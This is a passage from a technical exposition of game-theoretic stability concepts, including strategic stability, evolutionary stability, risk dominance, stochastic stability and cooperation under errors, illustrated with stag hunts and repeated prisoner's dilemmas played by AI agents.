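The extra option earns 1 more than playing safe in every column, so no rational player plays safe. Once playing safe is eliminated, cooperating earns 1 more than the extra option in both remaining columns. Both players therefore cooperate, and neither uses the extra option, even though adding it led to this result.

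A platform designer might be able to use this idea, for example by offering insurance that pays out when a partner plays safe. But the insurer would have to afford the payments, and agents would have to work through both steps of the argument. Mutual safety also has an index of +1, so adding a different option would make it the only equilibrium instead. Sustainability therefore does not favour cooperation over safety. No added option can make the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium the only one, and the same is true of mutual defection in the mediator game without a fee.

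McLennan's broader claim, the index +1 principle, combines a hypothesis with a theorem. The hypothesis is that people will keep repeating an isolated equilibrium only if some natural process of adjustment makes it stable. The theorem is that any isolated equilibrium made stable in this way has an index of +1. McLennan presents the principle as what one should normally expect, with possible exceptions.

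No experiment had set out to test the principle when McLennan wrote, but results from coordination games are broadly consistent with it. In a 1990 study by Russell Cooper and colleagues, seven groups of eleven people played 22 rounds with changing partners. Every group converged on a pure equilibrium, though sometimes everyone would have been better off at a different one. Changing the payoffs of a dominated strategy seemed to affect which equilibrium a group reached, although it could not have changed the index of any equilibrium. Other experiments were too short to be conclusive. In one with 15 rounds, pairs that stayed together often settled on a pure equilibrium, while players who kept changing partners did not.

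An index of +1 also does not guarantee stability. Suppose two agents each choose one of three message formats and get a point each if their choices match. The three pure equilibria have an index of +1 each, and the three that mix two formats have −1 each. The total must be +1, so the remaining equilibrium, in which both agents choose all three formats with equal probability, also has an index of +1 and counts as sustainable. But if one format becomes slightly more common, both agents do better by using it more, which moves them further from the equal mixture.

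The hypothesis may fit some AI agents less well than it fits crowds of people. McLennan points out that players who understand a gradual adjustment process will try to exploit it instead of following it. A capable agent that can predict how its partner will be updated might do the same.

### The outside-option dispute

Two equilibrium sets can also each be strategically stable when the index is 0. This happens in van Damme's outside-option game, where the first agent can either work alone or join a project and choose one of two methods. The second agent chooses among three plans for the project.

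| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work alone** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Join, method A** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 | 3, 0 |
| **Join, method B** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 |

Joining with method A while the second agent plays left is a strict equilibrium, so its index is +1. The first agent can also work alone in equilibrium if it expects the second to play middle with probability m between 1/3 and 2/3. Method A then earns 3(1 − m) and method B earns 3m, so neither earns more than the 2 it gets by working alone. All the equilibria in which the first agent works alone form one component, whose index must be 0.

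In 1994, Klaus Ritzberger rejected the outcome in which the first agent works alone because its component has index zero. Ritzberger also stated that Mertens's version of stability eliminates the component, and thought it likely that sets stable in that sense always lie in components with a nonzero index. Hillas and Kohlberg reply that both claims are wrong. If the first agent joined, the second agent would do worse by mixing left with right than by playing middle. Without those mixtures, the component splits into two sets, one mixing left with middle and the other mixing middle with right. Each set is stable by itself. Hillas and Kohlberg suggest that the two sets would have indices of +1 and −1 if they could be counted separately, and consider it somewhat unwarranted to reject an outcome because these indices cancel.

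Adding trembles, or rare mistakes, by the first agent supports this account. For almost every pattern of trembles, the game has one equilibrium near each set. Near the mixtures of left and middle, the agents' adjustments reinforce each other, as in the stag hunt, so the equilibrium has index −1. Near the mixtures of middle and right, the adjustments offset each other, as with the agent that cuts corners and the partner that checks, so the equilibrium has index +1.

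But a payoff change can remove both sets at once. Suppose keeping the middle plan ready costs the second agent 0.01, perhaps for a reserved server, even if the first agent works alone. The second agent then has no reason to keep it ready. Without middle, the first agent joins with method A, the second plays left, and both earn 3. This is now the only equilibrium. Trembles cannot remove both sets, because left and right average only 1.5 when the first agent joins by mistake, so at least one of them is always worse than middle.

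Hillas and Kohlberg's argument is strong if mistakes are the only disturbances. Working alone also survives small changes to the payoffs of the final outcomes, since the second agent never has to act and its plan costs nothing. The index of 0 matters if plans have running costs, as they often do for AI agents that reserve computing time or keep a model loaded. But the first agent could still work alone if only left had a running cost, because the mixtures of middle and right would remain, or if only right had one, because the mixtures of left and middle would remain. An assessor would therefore need to know what each unused plan costs before deciding whether the outcome is fragile.

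## Invading strategies: evolutionary stability

Newcomers to a group of agents, unlike mistakes or payoff changes, bring their own strategy and can multiply if it does well. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced a test of whether a strategy can resist such invasions in 1973. They considered a large population whose members meet in random pairs and reproduce according to their payoffs. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare mutant strategy can spread.

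### The two conditions

Let V(i, j) be the payoff that strategy i earns against strategy j. A resident strategy i is evolutionarily stable if one of these conditions holds for every alternative j:

- V(i, i) > V(j, i). Mutants do worse against residents than residents do.
- V(i, i) = V(j, i) and V(i, j) > V(j, j). Mutants do equally well against residents, but worse than residents against mutants.

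While mutants are rare, everyone mostly meets residents, so meetings with mutants matter only if there is a tie.

Any strategy that forms a strict equilibrium with itself meets the first condition, so cooperating and playing safe are both evolutionarily stable in the stag hunt. The mixed equilibrium passed the tests for perfection and strategic stability, but it is not evolutionarily stable. Always cooperating does as well against the 4/5 mixture as the mixture does against itself, but against a cooperator, another cooperator earns 9 and the mixture earns only 8.6, so cooperators spread.

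Defecting is not evolutionarily stable in the mediator game without a fee, for the same reason. A mutant that delegates does as well against defectors as they do against each other, and does better than they do against other delegators. A small fee makes mutual defection a strict equilibrium, so defecting becomes evolutionarily stable.

Neutral stability weakens the last inequality to V(i, j) ≥ V(j, j), so mutants may do as well as residents but not better.

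These definitions assume that every agent belongs to the same population. The test is stricter if buyers' agents and sellers' agents form separate populations. *Evolution of Preferences in Multiple Populations* (2018) states that a combination of strategies is then evolutionarily stable exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium, which rules out every mixed equilibrium.

### Invasion barriers and the replicator equation

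In the stag hunt, cooperating is the better choice while more than 80% of the population cooperates. A population of cooperators can therefore repel any group of safe players smaller than 20%, and this threshold is its invasion barrier against them. Weibull (2012) states in the lecture slides *Evolutionary Game Theory* that every evolutionarily stable strategy in a finite game has a uniform barrier, a single positive share below which every kind of mutant fails.

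The replicator equation describes what happens to the shares over time. If x is a strategy's share of the population, then

dx/dt = x × (the strategy's payoff − the population's average payoff).

The mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker derived the replicator equation in 1978 by assuming that each individual produces copies of itself at a rate equal to its payoff. Strategies that do better than average gain population share, and those that do worse lose it. The equation contains no mutation, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero.

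| Property of a strategy | What follows under the replicator equation |
|---|---|
| Evolutionarily stable, which includes every strict equilibrium | The population returns after a small disturbance (asymptotic stability) |
| Neutrally stable | The population stays nearby but may not return |
| Nash equilibrium only | The shares stay constant if nothing disturbs them |

In games with two strategies, asymptotic stability also implies evolutionary stability, but with three or more it does not always. Weibull adds that an evolutionarily stable strategy is never weakly dominated and forms a proper equilibrium with itself. An evolutionarily stable strategy therefore also passes Selten's and Myerson's tests, but some games have no such strategy.

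### What reproduction means for AI systems

AI agents' strategies can spread without biological reproduction in at least three ways. Users may switch to agents that have earned more for other users. Developers may copy a successful agent's prompt or train a new model on its outputs. During training, developers may keep the versions that score best or reinforce the behaviour that earned the most reward.

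The theory also applies without biological reproduction. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in their handbook chapter *Evolutionary Game Theory*, note that the replicator equation can also describe people who imitate others with higher payoffs. They add that with only two strategies, any process in which the strategy with the higher payoff gains share leads to the same conclusion about stability. With more strategies, the process matters, and Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs*, advise choosing one that suits the application.

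An assessor also has to find out which score developers use to choose the agents they copy. Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, because it defects only after the partner has. Where tit-for-tat had the higher average payoff, it would spread if developers copied the agents with the highest totals, but it would lose share to always-defect if they copied the winner of each match.

The timing of change can also affect whether a population settles into a stable mixture. The replicator equation assumes gradual change, but a model release can replace much of a population at once. Cressman and Apaloo describe a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the equal mixture of the three moves is evolutionarily stable, and a population that changes continuously spirals in towards it. If the population changes in separate generations, the same mixture can be unstable.

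### Tit-for-tat against always-defect

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a continuation probability of 0.9, suppose tit-for-tat has a share x of the population and always-defect has the rest. The average payoffs are:

Tit-for-tat: 30x + 9(1 − x) = 9 + 21x

Always-defect: 14x + 10(1 − x) = 10 + 4x

Tit-for-tat does better when 17x > 1, so its share must exceed 1/17, or about 6%. At 10%, for example, it earns 11.1 and always-defect earns 10.4. Both strategies are evolutionarily stable if no others exist, but tit-for-tat players can repel defectors up to a share of 16/17, while defectors can repel tit-for-tat only up to 1/17.

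A barrier of 1/17 is of little use in a small group. Weibull points out that the smallest possible invasion of a population of N is 1/N. In a group of ten that is 10%, which is above the barrier, but a lone tit-for-tat agent still does worse than the defectors because it has nobody to cooperate with. If there are two tit-for-tat agents and everyone plays everyone else, each of them scores 30 + 8 × 9 = 102, while each defector scores 2 × 14 + 7 × 10 = 98.

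Other retaliatory strategies share this advantage with tit-for-tat. *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* reports that, under a standard evolutionary process, conditionally cooperative strategies that retaliate need the smallest share of the population to become stable, and less efficient strategies need larger shares.

### Drift towards unconditional cooperation

Always-cooperate makes tit-for-tat much less secure. The table gives the payoff of the strategy in each row.

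| | Against tit-for-tat | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat** | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| **Always-cooperate** | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| **Always-defect** | 14 | 50 | 10 |

Tit-for-tat and always-cooperate each earn 30 against themselves and against each other. If nobody defects, they behave identically, so selection cannot favour one over the other. Tit-for-tat is therefore neutrally stable but no longer evolutionarily stable.

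Chance can then change their shares. Suppose 100 agents copy one another at random and one of them always cooperates. Random copying leaves that strategy's expected share at 1%, so the probability that it reaches 45% before dying out is about 1/45, or 2%. Any single mutant strategy is unlikely to spread that far, but new ones keep appearing.

If a share c of the population always cooperates and the rest play tit-for-tat, a rare defector earns 14(1 − c) + 50c = 14 + 36c, while everyone else earns about 30. Defectors therefore do better when c exceeds 16/36, or about 44%. Tit-for-tat outscores always-cooperate by 9 points per defector met, so selection favours it only in proportion to the number of defectors. If 0.1% of the population defects, that advantage averages 0.009 points on a total of about 30, and random variation can easily outweigh it.

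Defectors can spread once always-cooperate's share passes 44%, but they do not necessarily take over. They gain mostly at the expense of always-cooperate, so as they multiply, tit-for-tat makes up more of the remaining cooperators. Let t, c and d be the shares of tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and always-defect. With these payoffs, 16t − 2c − d never changes sign under the replicator equation. The defectors eventually die out if it is positive and take over if it is negative. When the first defectors arrive, d is close to zero, so they take over only if c is more than eight times t, which means always-cooperate's share is above 8/9, or about 89%.

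Suppose always-cooperate has reached 60% of the population when a few defectors appear. They grow to about 21% and then disappear, leaving always-cooperate at about 26%. Occasional defectors can therefore protect cooperation by reducing always-cooperate's share before it gets near 89%, so a long period without defectors is the greater danger.

Something similar could happen to AI agents whose partners reliably cooperate. A developer might shorten an agent's prompt or train its model to be more agreeable, and so remove the agent's tendency to retaliate without lowering its score. Testing each new version against a defector would reveal the change.

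If being able to retaliate lowers a strategy's payoff, selection removes that ability. *In and out of equilibrium II* (van Veelen and García, 2012) subtracts a small amount from a strategy's payoff for every internal state it needs. Tit-for-tat needs one state for cooperating and one for defecting, while always-cooperate needs only the first, so always-cooperate gets a slightly higher payoff among cooperators. With any such deduction, always-defect is the only evolutionarily stable strategy. For an AI agent, the deduction could represent the storage and computing time needed to keep track of its partners.

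Van Veelen and García show that some partly cooperative strategies can still be neutrally stable, but all of these start by defecting. One kind defects for a fixed number of rounds, then cooperates, and starts over if its partner defects during the cooperative phase. It punishes by repeating the defections that open every match, so a mutant cannot save anything by leaving them out.

With the payoffs used here, one opening defection is too weak a punishment. A player in the cooperative phase expects 30 from continuing to cooperate and 30.2 from defecting once. With two opening defections, defecting once brings only 28.6. The strategy is then neutrally stable if the cost per state is small enough, but two players who use it expect 26.2 each, instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating from the start.

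### Boyd and Lorberbaum's result

The political scientist Robert Axelrod made tit-for-tat famous when it won his two computer tournaments, and he argued that reciprocal cooperation is likely to evolve when individuals meet repeatedly. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) cast doubt on several of his conclusions in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. According to the result in their title, neither tit-for-tat nor always-defect is evolutionarily stable.

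Brembs (1996), in *Chaos, cheating and cooperation*, explains that a strategy can have a "twin" that plays identically to it when the two meet, but differently against some third strategy. If the twin does better against the third strategy, even a few players of that strategy give the twin an advantage.

For tit-for-tat, the twin could be tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row. The third strategy is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Tit-for-tat and suspicious tit-for-tat take turns defecting, which gives tit-for-tat an expected score of 23.7 points. Tit-for-two-tats doesn't retaliate against the opening defection, so both players cooperate from the second round and its expected score is 27. As long as mutation keeps producing a few suspicious players, selection favours tit-for-two-tats over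 tit-for-tat, even without drift.

The proof applies if the continuation probability is above a threshold, which is 1/3 for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Van Veelen and García credit a 1984 paper by Selten and Peter Hammerstein with an earlier proof that no pure strategy is evolutionarily stable. Lorberbaum extended the result to mixed strategies in 1994. These results all assume that players never make mistakes. *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (1989) shows that some pure strategies can be evolutionarily stable if players do make mistakes.

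The disagreement with Axelrod was partly about definitions. Kuhn (2025), in *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games*, compares four stability conditions for a resident strategy. All four require that no alternative earn more against the resident than the resident does against itself. They differ in how they treat an alternative that earns the same.

| Condition | Requirement if there is a tie | Does tit-for-tat pass? |
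|---|---|---|
| Axelrod's collective stability | None | Yes |
| Neutral stability | The resident does at least as well against the alternative as the alternative does against itself | Yes |
| Maynard Smith's evolutionary stability | The resident does strictly better against the alternative | No, because of always-cooperate |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum's condition | The resident does at least as well as the alternative against every third strategy | No, because of tit-for-two-tats |

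No strategy in the repeated game meets either of the last two conditions. Neutral stability is too permissive, since Kuhn reports that neutrally stable strategies exist at every level of cooperation from 0% to 100%. An assessor who knows only that an arrangement is neutrally stable therefore knows little about how long it will last.

### Indirect invasions

In *Robustness against indirect invasions*, van Veelen (2012) distinguishes neutrally stable strategies by whether the neutral mutants they admit can allow other mutants to invade. In an indirect invasion, a neutral mutant drifts in and gives a second mutant an advantage it would not have had against the original population. For example, always-cooperate can drift into a tit-for-tat population and enable always-defect to displace tit-for-tat.

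García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, even one in which everyone defects, has such a path out if the continuation probability is high enough. For example, suspicious tit-for-tat can drift into a population of defectors because it defects for as long as they do. Once its share reaches about 10%, a strategy that cooperates for two rounds and then copies its partner can spread. With the payoffs used here, that strategy averages 27 points against suspicious tit-for-tat and 8.1 against always-defect, while the other strategies earn about 10.

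Populations follow these paths in simulations. In *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, García and van Veelen (2018) represent strategies as small machines with any number of internal states. In each generation, the machines play in random pairs and leave copies in proportion to their payoffs. A few copies mutate by gaining or losing a state, or by changing an action or a transition between states. Large populations spend almost all their time at or near Nash equilibria, but they keep moving between cooperative and uncooperative ones. Indirect invasions account for more than 80% of the departures from equilibrium in populations above 500, and up to 100% in populations of 1,000.

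García and van Veelen conclude that more intelligent players would not escape these cycles, because the theory covers every strategy that a computer can carry out. They expect the level of cooperation to depend more on which mutants appear, and how often, than on intelligence. That is fairly encouraging for AI systems, since developers have some control over which new versions they release. But the result is limited in what it predicts for these systems, because the theory allows any strategy to appear eventually, while a fleet of agents may be in service for only a few years and its developer could reject every version that fails to retaliate.

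### Swinkels's sets of equilibria

Evolutionary stability may also be too demanding, because the mutant that upsets a strategy can itself be very unstable. *Evolutionary Stability with Equilibrium Entrants* (Swinkels, 1992) therefore considers only entrants whose strategy is a best reply in the population that includes them. The solution is a set of Nash equilibria that small groups of such entrants cannot move the population out of.

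Weibull gives an example in which two players first decide whether to enter a prisoner's dilemma. If either declines, both get 2. If both enter, each gets 4 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets, say, 5 while the cooperator gets 0. Declining is not even neutrally stable, because mutants that enter and cooperate earn 4 whenever they meet each other. But those mutants are not playing a best reply, since they would earn more by defecting. Swinkels's test therefore excludes them, and declining passes the test.

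Whether to disregard such entrants depends on where new agents come from. A developer that optimises an agent against its likely partners would probably not release one so easy to exploit. Fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose might produce one by accident, and it could still spread for a while before defectors exploited it.

The restriction to satisfied entrants brings the evolutionary test closer to the requirements of Kohlberg and Mertens. Swinkels's sets survive repeated deletion of weakly dominated strategies, and adding duplicates of existing strategies does not affect them. In generic two-player games with several moves, they lead to payoffs consistent with proper equilibria. *Evolution and Strategic Stability* (Swinkels, 1992) also gives a simple condition that guarantees a set contains a strategically stable subset, and this condition arises naturally in evolutionary settings.

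A strategically stable equilibrium can fail Swinkels's test, as mutual tit-for-tat does when the other options are always-cooperate and always-defect. It is strategically stable because every tremble includes some accidental defection, which makes tit-for-tat strictly better than always-cooperate, but Swinkels's entrants need not include defectors. Agents that always cooperate are satisfied with 30 points, so a set that contains tit-for-tat must also contain the mixtures in which up to 44% of agents always cooperate. At 44%, a small group of defectors would be satisfied too, and their entry would take the population out of equilibrium. So no set that meets Swinkels's definition can contain tit-for-tat in this game, whereas always-defect forms one by itself.

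## How large a disturbance an equilibrium tolerates

Mutual cooperation and mutual safety in the stag hunt have passed the same tests so far. Both are trembling-hand perfect and strategically stable, both have an index of +1, and both strategies are evolutionarily stable. Kohlberg and Mertens did not expect their theory to distinguish a better equilibrium of this kind from a worse one. *Rooted Potential and Static Stability in Games* (Milchtaich, 2023) recalls their comment on a game that pays both players 3 for matching on one action, 1 for matching on the other and nothing for a mismatch. They had nothing to say about the difference between the two matching equilibria, which they considered a matter for bargaining before play.

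Those tests concern arbitrarily small disturbances. But real price changes and error rates have definite sizes, and the two equilibria of the stag hunt differ greatly in how large a disturbance they tolerate.

### Margins for payoff changes and errors

At a strict equilibrium, let m be the smallest loss any player would suffer by being the only one to change strategy. If each payoff can shift by up to x, the equilibrium payoff may fall by x while the payoff from deviating rises by x, so the gap shrinks by at most 2x. The equilibrium therefore remains an equilibrium if every payoff changes by less than m/2.

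Suppose the partner errs with probability e and otherwise plays its part. Deviating loses at least m if the partner plays its part and gains at most D if it errs. Staying is better if (1 − e)m > eD, so the equilibrium holds at error rates below m/(m + D).

In the stag hunt, if only one player abandons cooperation, it gets 7 instead of 9, so m = 2. If the partner plays safe by mistake, a player that also plays safe gets 8 instead of 0, so D = 8. For mutual safety, m = 8 and D = 2. The table also includes two games from earlier sections, the one in which the first agent can work alone for 8.5 and the mediator game with a fee of 0.1.

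| Equilibrium | m | D | Survives payoff changes below | Survives error rates below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, both cooperate | 2 | 8 | 1 | 20% |
| Stag hunt, both play safe | 8 | 2 | 4 | 80% |
| Joining game, join and cooperate | 0.5 | 8.5 | 0.25 | 5.6% |
| Mediator game, both delegate | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 95% |
| Mediator game, both defect | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 5% |

The margins help with a problem the index left open. With a fee of 0.01 for delegating, mutual defection passes every test based on tiny disturbances, but it survives only payoff changes below 0.005 and error rates below 0.5%, so an assessor can reasonably treat it as fragile.

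Payoff changes and errors also reduce the same margin. When both are present, staying is better if m − 2x > e(m + D). If agents in the stag hunt err 10% of the time, cooperation therefore survives only payoff changes below 0.5, compared with 1 when they make no errors.

In larger groups, e is the probability that at least one partner errs. Suppose ten agents share a project that fails if any one of them plays safe, with the payoffs of the stag hunt. If they err independently, each must keep its error rate below about 2.4%, because nine partners at that rate produce at least one error about 20% of the time. If the nine always err together, each can err up to 20% of the time. Shared faults therefore make cooperation easier to sustain here, although they made the fallback service worthwhile in the earlier example of the two copies.

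The payoff margin, unlike the error margin, depends on the units of the payoffs, so an assessor can compare payoff margins only between games that use the same scale. Both formulas assume the worst case. If a partner has several possible mistakes and only one makes deviating attractive, the true tolerance is higher. A later section estimates these margins from the recorded play of language models.

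### Risk dominance and p-dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed risk dominance in 1988 to choose between two strict equilibria. In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium tolerates an error rate above 50%. In the stag hunt, this is mutual safety. In games without that symmetry, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. For the stag hunt, the products are 8 × 8 = 64 for safety and 2 × 2 = 4 for cooperation.

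Milchtaich explains the idea by asking what happens after one player deviates. Whether the players start from mutual safety or mutual cooperation, a single deviation leaves one agent cooperating and the other playing safe. The cooperating agent can then gain 8 by switching to safety, while the other can gain only 2 by switching to cooperation, so the stronger incentive is towards safety. These incentives do not depend on which equilibrium is better for the players. Subtracting 7 from a player's payoff whenever its partner cooperates, as Hillas and Kohlberg did, makes mutual safety the better outcome without affecting risk dominance.

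Shin, Rob and Morris (1995), in *p-Dominance and Belief Potential*, introduced a measure that also works for games with many actions. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's action is a best reply whenever that player assigns probability at least p to the others playing their parts. The lowest such p is 0.8 for cooperation in the stag hunt and 0.2 for safety. Each value is one minus the tolerable error rate, so a lower p means a more robust equilibrium.

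The required confidence, p, can differ between players. In a two-by-two game, an equilibrium is risk dominant exactly when the two players' values of p add up to less than 1. For cooperation in the stag hunt they add up to 1.6, so cooperation is not risk dominant.

A platform could bring the sum below 1 by insuring only one of the agents. Suppose the first agent gets 7.9 instead of 0 when it cooperates and its partner plays safe. It then needs less than 5% confidence that its partner will cooperate. The second agent still needs 80%, so the sum falls to about 0.85 and cooperation is risk dominant. The platform pays nothing while both agents cooperate. Any payout that leaves the first agent with more than 7.5 would be enough. If the platform insures both agents, each would need to be left with more than 6.

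### Doubts about the partner's payoffs

Rubinstein's example of the automatic confirmations showed that a very unlikely exception can rule out cooperation. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*, turned this into a general test. They call an equilibrium robust if some behaviour close to it is still an equilibrium in every game whose payoffs are almost always those described, whatever the players know about the exceptions and about one another.

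The value of p determines how far a doubt can spread. Suppose that in 1 case out of 1,000, one agent has an overriding reason to play safe, and that each agent stops cooperating once it sees more than a 20% chance that its partner will play safe. If the second agent cannot tell the exceptional case from nearly four normal ones, it plays safe in all of them. Those four cases can lead the first agent to play safe in nearly sixteen more, which can lead the second to play safe in nearly 64 more. The total number of affected cases grows from 1 to about 5, 21, 85 and 341, and a fifth step would take it past 1,000.

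For safe play, the same calculation gives a shrinking series. An agent stops playing safe only if it thinks its partner is more than 80% likely to cooperate, so each exceptional case can affect at most a quarter of a case at the next step. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + … never exceeds 4/3, so if payoffs are exceptional 0.1% of the time, there is always an equilibrium in which both agents play safe in at least 99.86% of cases.

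This reasoning underlies a theorem in the fuller working paper, Kajii and Morris (1995), that an equilibrium is robust if the players' values of p add up to less than 1. The condition becomes harder to meet as the number of players grows. Suppose agents choose between two message formats and earn something only if they all choose the same one. With two agents, the theorem covers the better format if it pays more than the other, but with ten agents it must pay more than nine times as much.

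Some games have no robust equilibrium. Kajii and Morris construct a three-player game whose only Nash equilibrium is strict, yet even a very small doubt of the right kind can prevent anyone from playing it. This result is harsher than any from the tests based on trembles, and it depends on how freely the agents' doubts can be correlated. If an agent's information about its own payoffs reveals nothing about its partner's situation, every strict equilibrium is robust. In the stag hunt, agents with normal payoffs can then keep cooperating as long as each partner has less than a 20% chance of having unusual payoffs, which is the same margin as for errors.

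Every strict equilibrium is also robust if there is a fixed limit on the number of possible situations and exceptions are rare enough. A designer could use this by capping the number of confirmations the agents exchange. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost and the exchange stops after ten messages. The agent that sends the tenth is 99% sure that it arrived, and the agent that receives it knows that the exchange is complete. Both can then cooperate, because 99% is above the 80% they need. Without a cap, there is no final message, and the doubt spreads to agents at every message count.

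A single broadcast of the terms could also work, even over a poor connection. If each agent independently has a 10% chance of missing it, an agent that receives it is 90% sure that its partner did too. Monderer and Samet's condition requires near certainty at every level of belief because it covers all strict equilibria, but 80% at each level is enough for this stag hunt.

Real agents may not follow a doubt through five steps of reasoning. Rubinstein and others argue that players with limited reasoning may act as if everyone knew the payoffs. Kajii and Morris reply that limited reasoning need not favour cooperation. A sensible rule for such a player might be to choose the efficient equilibrium when someone has publicly announced the payoffs, and otherwise to choose an action that belongs to an equilibrium whatever the details. In the stag hunt, a player following this rule cooperates after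 an announcement and plays safe without one.

### Conventions under constant random change

The invasion tests in the previous section followed one disturbance at a time. If a group runs for long enough, random mistakes will sometimes coincide and push it from one equilibrium to another. Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied such groups in 1993, as did H. Peyton Young in *The Evolution of Conventions* the same year. In Young's model, players drawn from a large population usually choose their best reply to a sample of past play, but occasionally experiment or make mistakes. As mistakes become rarer, the population spends almost all its time at certain equilibria, which Young calls stochastically stable. In two-by-two games these are essentially the risk-dominant equilibria, but in larger games the stochastically stable and risk-dominant equilibria can differ.

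Suppose 20 agents play the stag hunt. In each period, every agent chooses the best reply to the share of the group that cooperated in the previous period, but does the opposite by mistake 5% of the time. If everyone has been cooperating, five simultaneous mistakes reduce the share of cooperators to 75%, and the group switches to playing safe. Switching back to cooperation takes 17 simultaneous mistakes. Five or more mistakes coincide about once in 390 periods, and 17 or more about once in 13 quintillion. The group therefore plays safe nearly all the time.

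How soon cooperation ends depends heavily on the error rate and the size of the group.

| Group | Error rate | Average wait before cooperation ends |
|---|---|---|
| 20 agents | 5% | 390 periods |
| 20 agents | 1% | 730,000 periods |
| 100 agents | 5% | 48 million periods |

The economist Glenn Ellison pointed out in 1993 that such switches can take "incredibly long", as *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) reports. If people reconsider a convention once a day, 730,000 periods take 2,000 years, so stochastic stability has little bearing on what they will see. Software agents that adjust once a second would complete as many periods in about eight and a half days. An assessor therefore needs to know how often the agents revise their behaviour as well as how often they err.

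The wait can also be much shorter if each agent interacts with only a few others. If the 20 agents form a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours, an agent with one safe neighbour faces a 50% chance of a safe partner, so it plays safe. If two adjacent agents play safe by mistake, each gives the other a reason to continue, and the agents on either side of them follow. At an error rate of 1%, some adjacent pair errs together about once in 500 periods, compared with the 730,000 periods it takes to upset a fully mixed group. Making the ring larger does not lengthen the wait, because a larger ring has more adjacent pairs that could err.

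These results assume that mistakes are equally common at both equilibria. James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that suitably chosen error rates can lead to the selection of any stable state of the underlying process. Suppose the 20 agents err only 0.02% of the time while cooperating but experiment 10% of the time while playing safe, perhaps because their designer told them to explore when payoffs are low. Cooperation then lasts longer on average than safe play. But the group would need more than 100 trillion periods to switch in either direction, so it would stay where it started.

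These counts are also of little use unless agents make mistakes independently. If all 20 agents are copies that receive the same updates, one faulty update can change every agent's action at once. A group that switches only in this way, at the same rate in both directions, would spend half its time cooperating, and the difference between five mistakes and 17 would not matter. For such a group, the rate of shared faults is more informative than risk dominance.

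### Whether a promise can move agents to cooperation

Agents that play safe could try to avoid the long wait by agreeing to cooperate. Aumann argued in 1990 that a promise carries no information if even an agent that intends to play safe would make it. His argument does not apply to the stag hunt used so far.

The argument does apply if the 7 and the 8 change places.

| | Cooperate | Play safe |
|---|---|---|
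| **Cooperate** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Play safe** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

An agent that was less than 87.5% confident in its partner before hearing a promise should therefore still play safe afterwards. Mutual cooperation remains a strict equilibrium, but in Aumann's view an agreement to play it is not self-enforcing.

A common reply is that the argument assumes the speaker has already decided what to do. An undecided agent that expects its partner to believe its promise does better by keeping it, since cooperating then earns 9 and playing safe earns 8. Believing the promise is therefore consistent, but the partner need not believe it. In experiments by Clark and colleagues, announcements in games of this type still helped a little, which supports a middle position.

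The argument is also limited in scope. Hillas and Kohlberg cite it as a difficulty for the view that players reach equilibrium by negotiating beforehand, one of several explanations they consider. Agents that have cooperated with each other many times can base their confidence on that record instead of a promise.

Evidence of what a partner is preparing to do could replace the promise. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) studies stag hunts with the same ordering of payoffs as the table above. Each player first prepares an action, then gets a noisy signal of what the other has prepared, and then either executes the plan or starts again at a small cost. Nothing happens until both are willing to execute. Without mistakes, both players can still end up playing safe. But if the partner prepares and carries out cooperation by mistake 1%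 of the time, a player can keep preparing to cooperate and wait for a signal that its partner has done the same.

With signals that are 99.9% accurate and a loss of 0.1% of the payoff for each restart, this waiting strategy earns about 7.5, compared with 7.01 from always playing safe, so mutual safety is no longer an equilibrium. Kuhle proves that as signals become more precise and each restart loses less of the payoff, small trembles make the probability of cooperation approach one in every equilibrium, even when safety is risk dominant.

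Even 99% accurate signals are not accurate enough. Half of the apparent cooperators are then false alarms, because true cooperation is as rare as a misreading. Executing on such a signal earns about 4.5, which is less than the player would get by staying safe. The result also depends on each player being able to veto execution. If either can force the plans through without a penalty, all the equilibria of the original stag hunt return. Two purchasing agents might meet both conditions if they can inspect each other's draft orders and neither order goes out until both confirm.

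Changing one payoff could be simpler. If a developer or platform deducts 2 points from an agent that plays safe against a cooperator, the 8 in the table becomes 6. An agent that plans to play safe then prefers a safe partner, so it has no reason to make a false promise. The deduction also raises the loss from abandoning cooperation from 1 point to 3, and the error rate that cooperation can survive from 12.5% to 30%.

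## Repeated cooperation when mistakes are common

The margins in the previous section show how often a partner can err before cooperating stops being worthwhile in a single game. In a repeated game, a mistake also affects later rounds, because the other agent may retaliate and provoke further retaliation. So the damage can depend more on how agents respond to errors than on how often they err.

### Two tit-for-tat players after one slip

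Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and one of them defects by mistake. In the next round, that player copies its partner's cooperation, while the partner copies the defection. They keep taking turns to defect, so each averages 2.5 a round instead of 3.

Only another mistake can end this pattern. If the player due to defect cooperates instead, both go back to cooperating. If the player due to cooperate defects instead, both defect until one of them makes another mistake.

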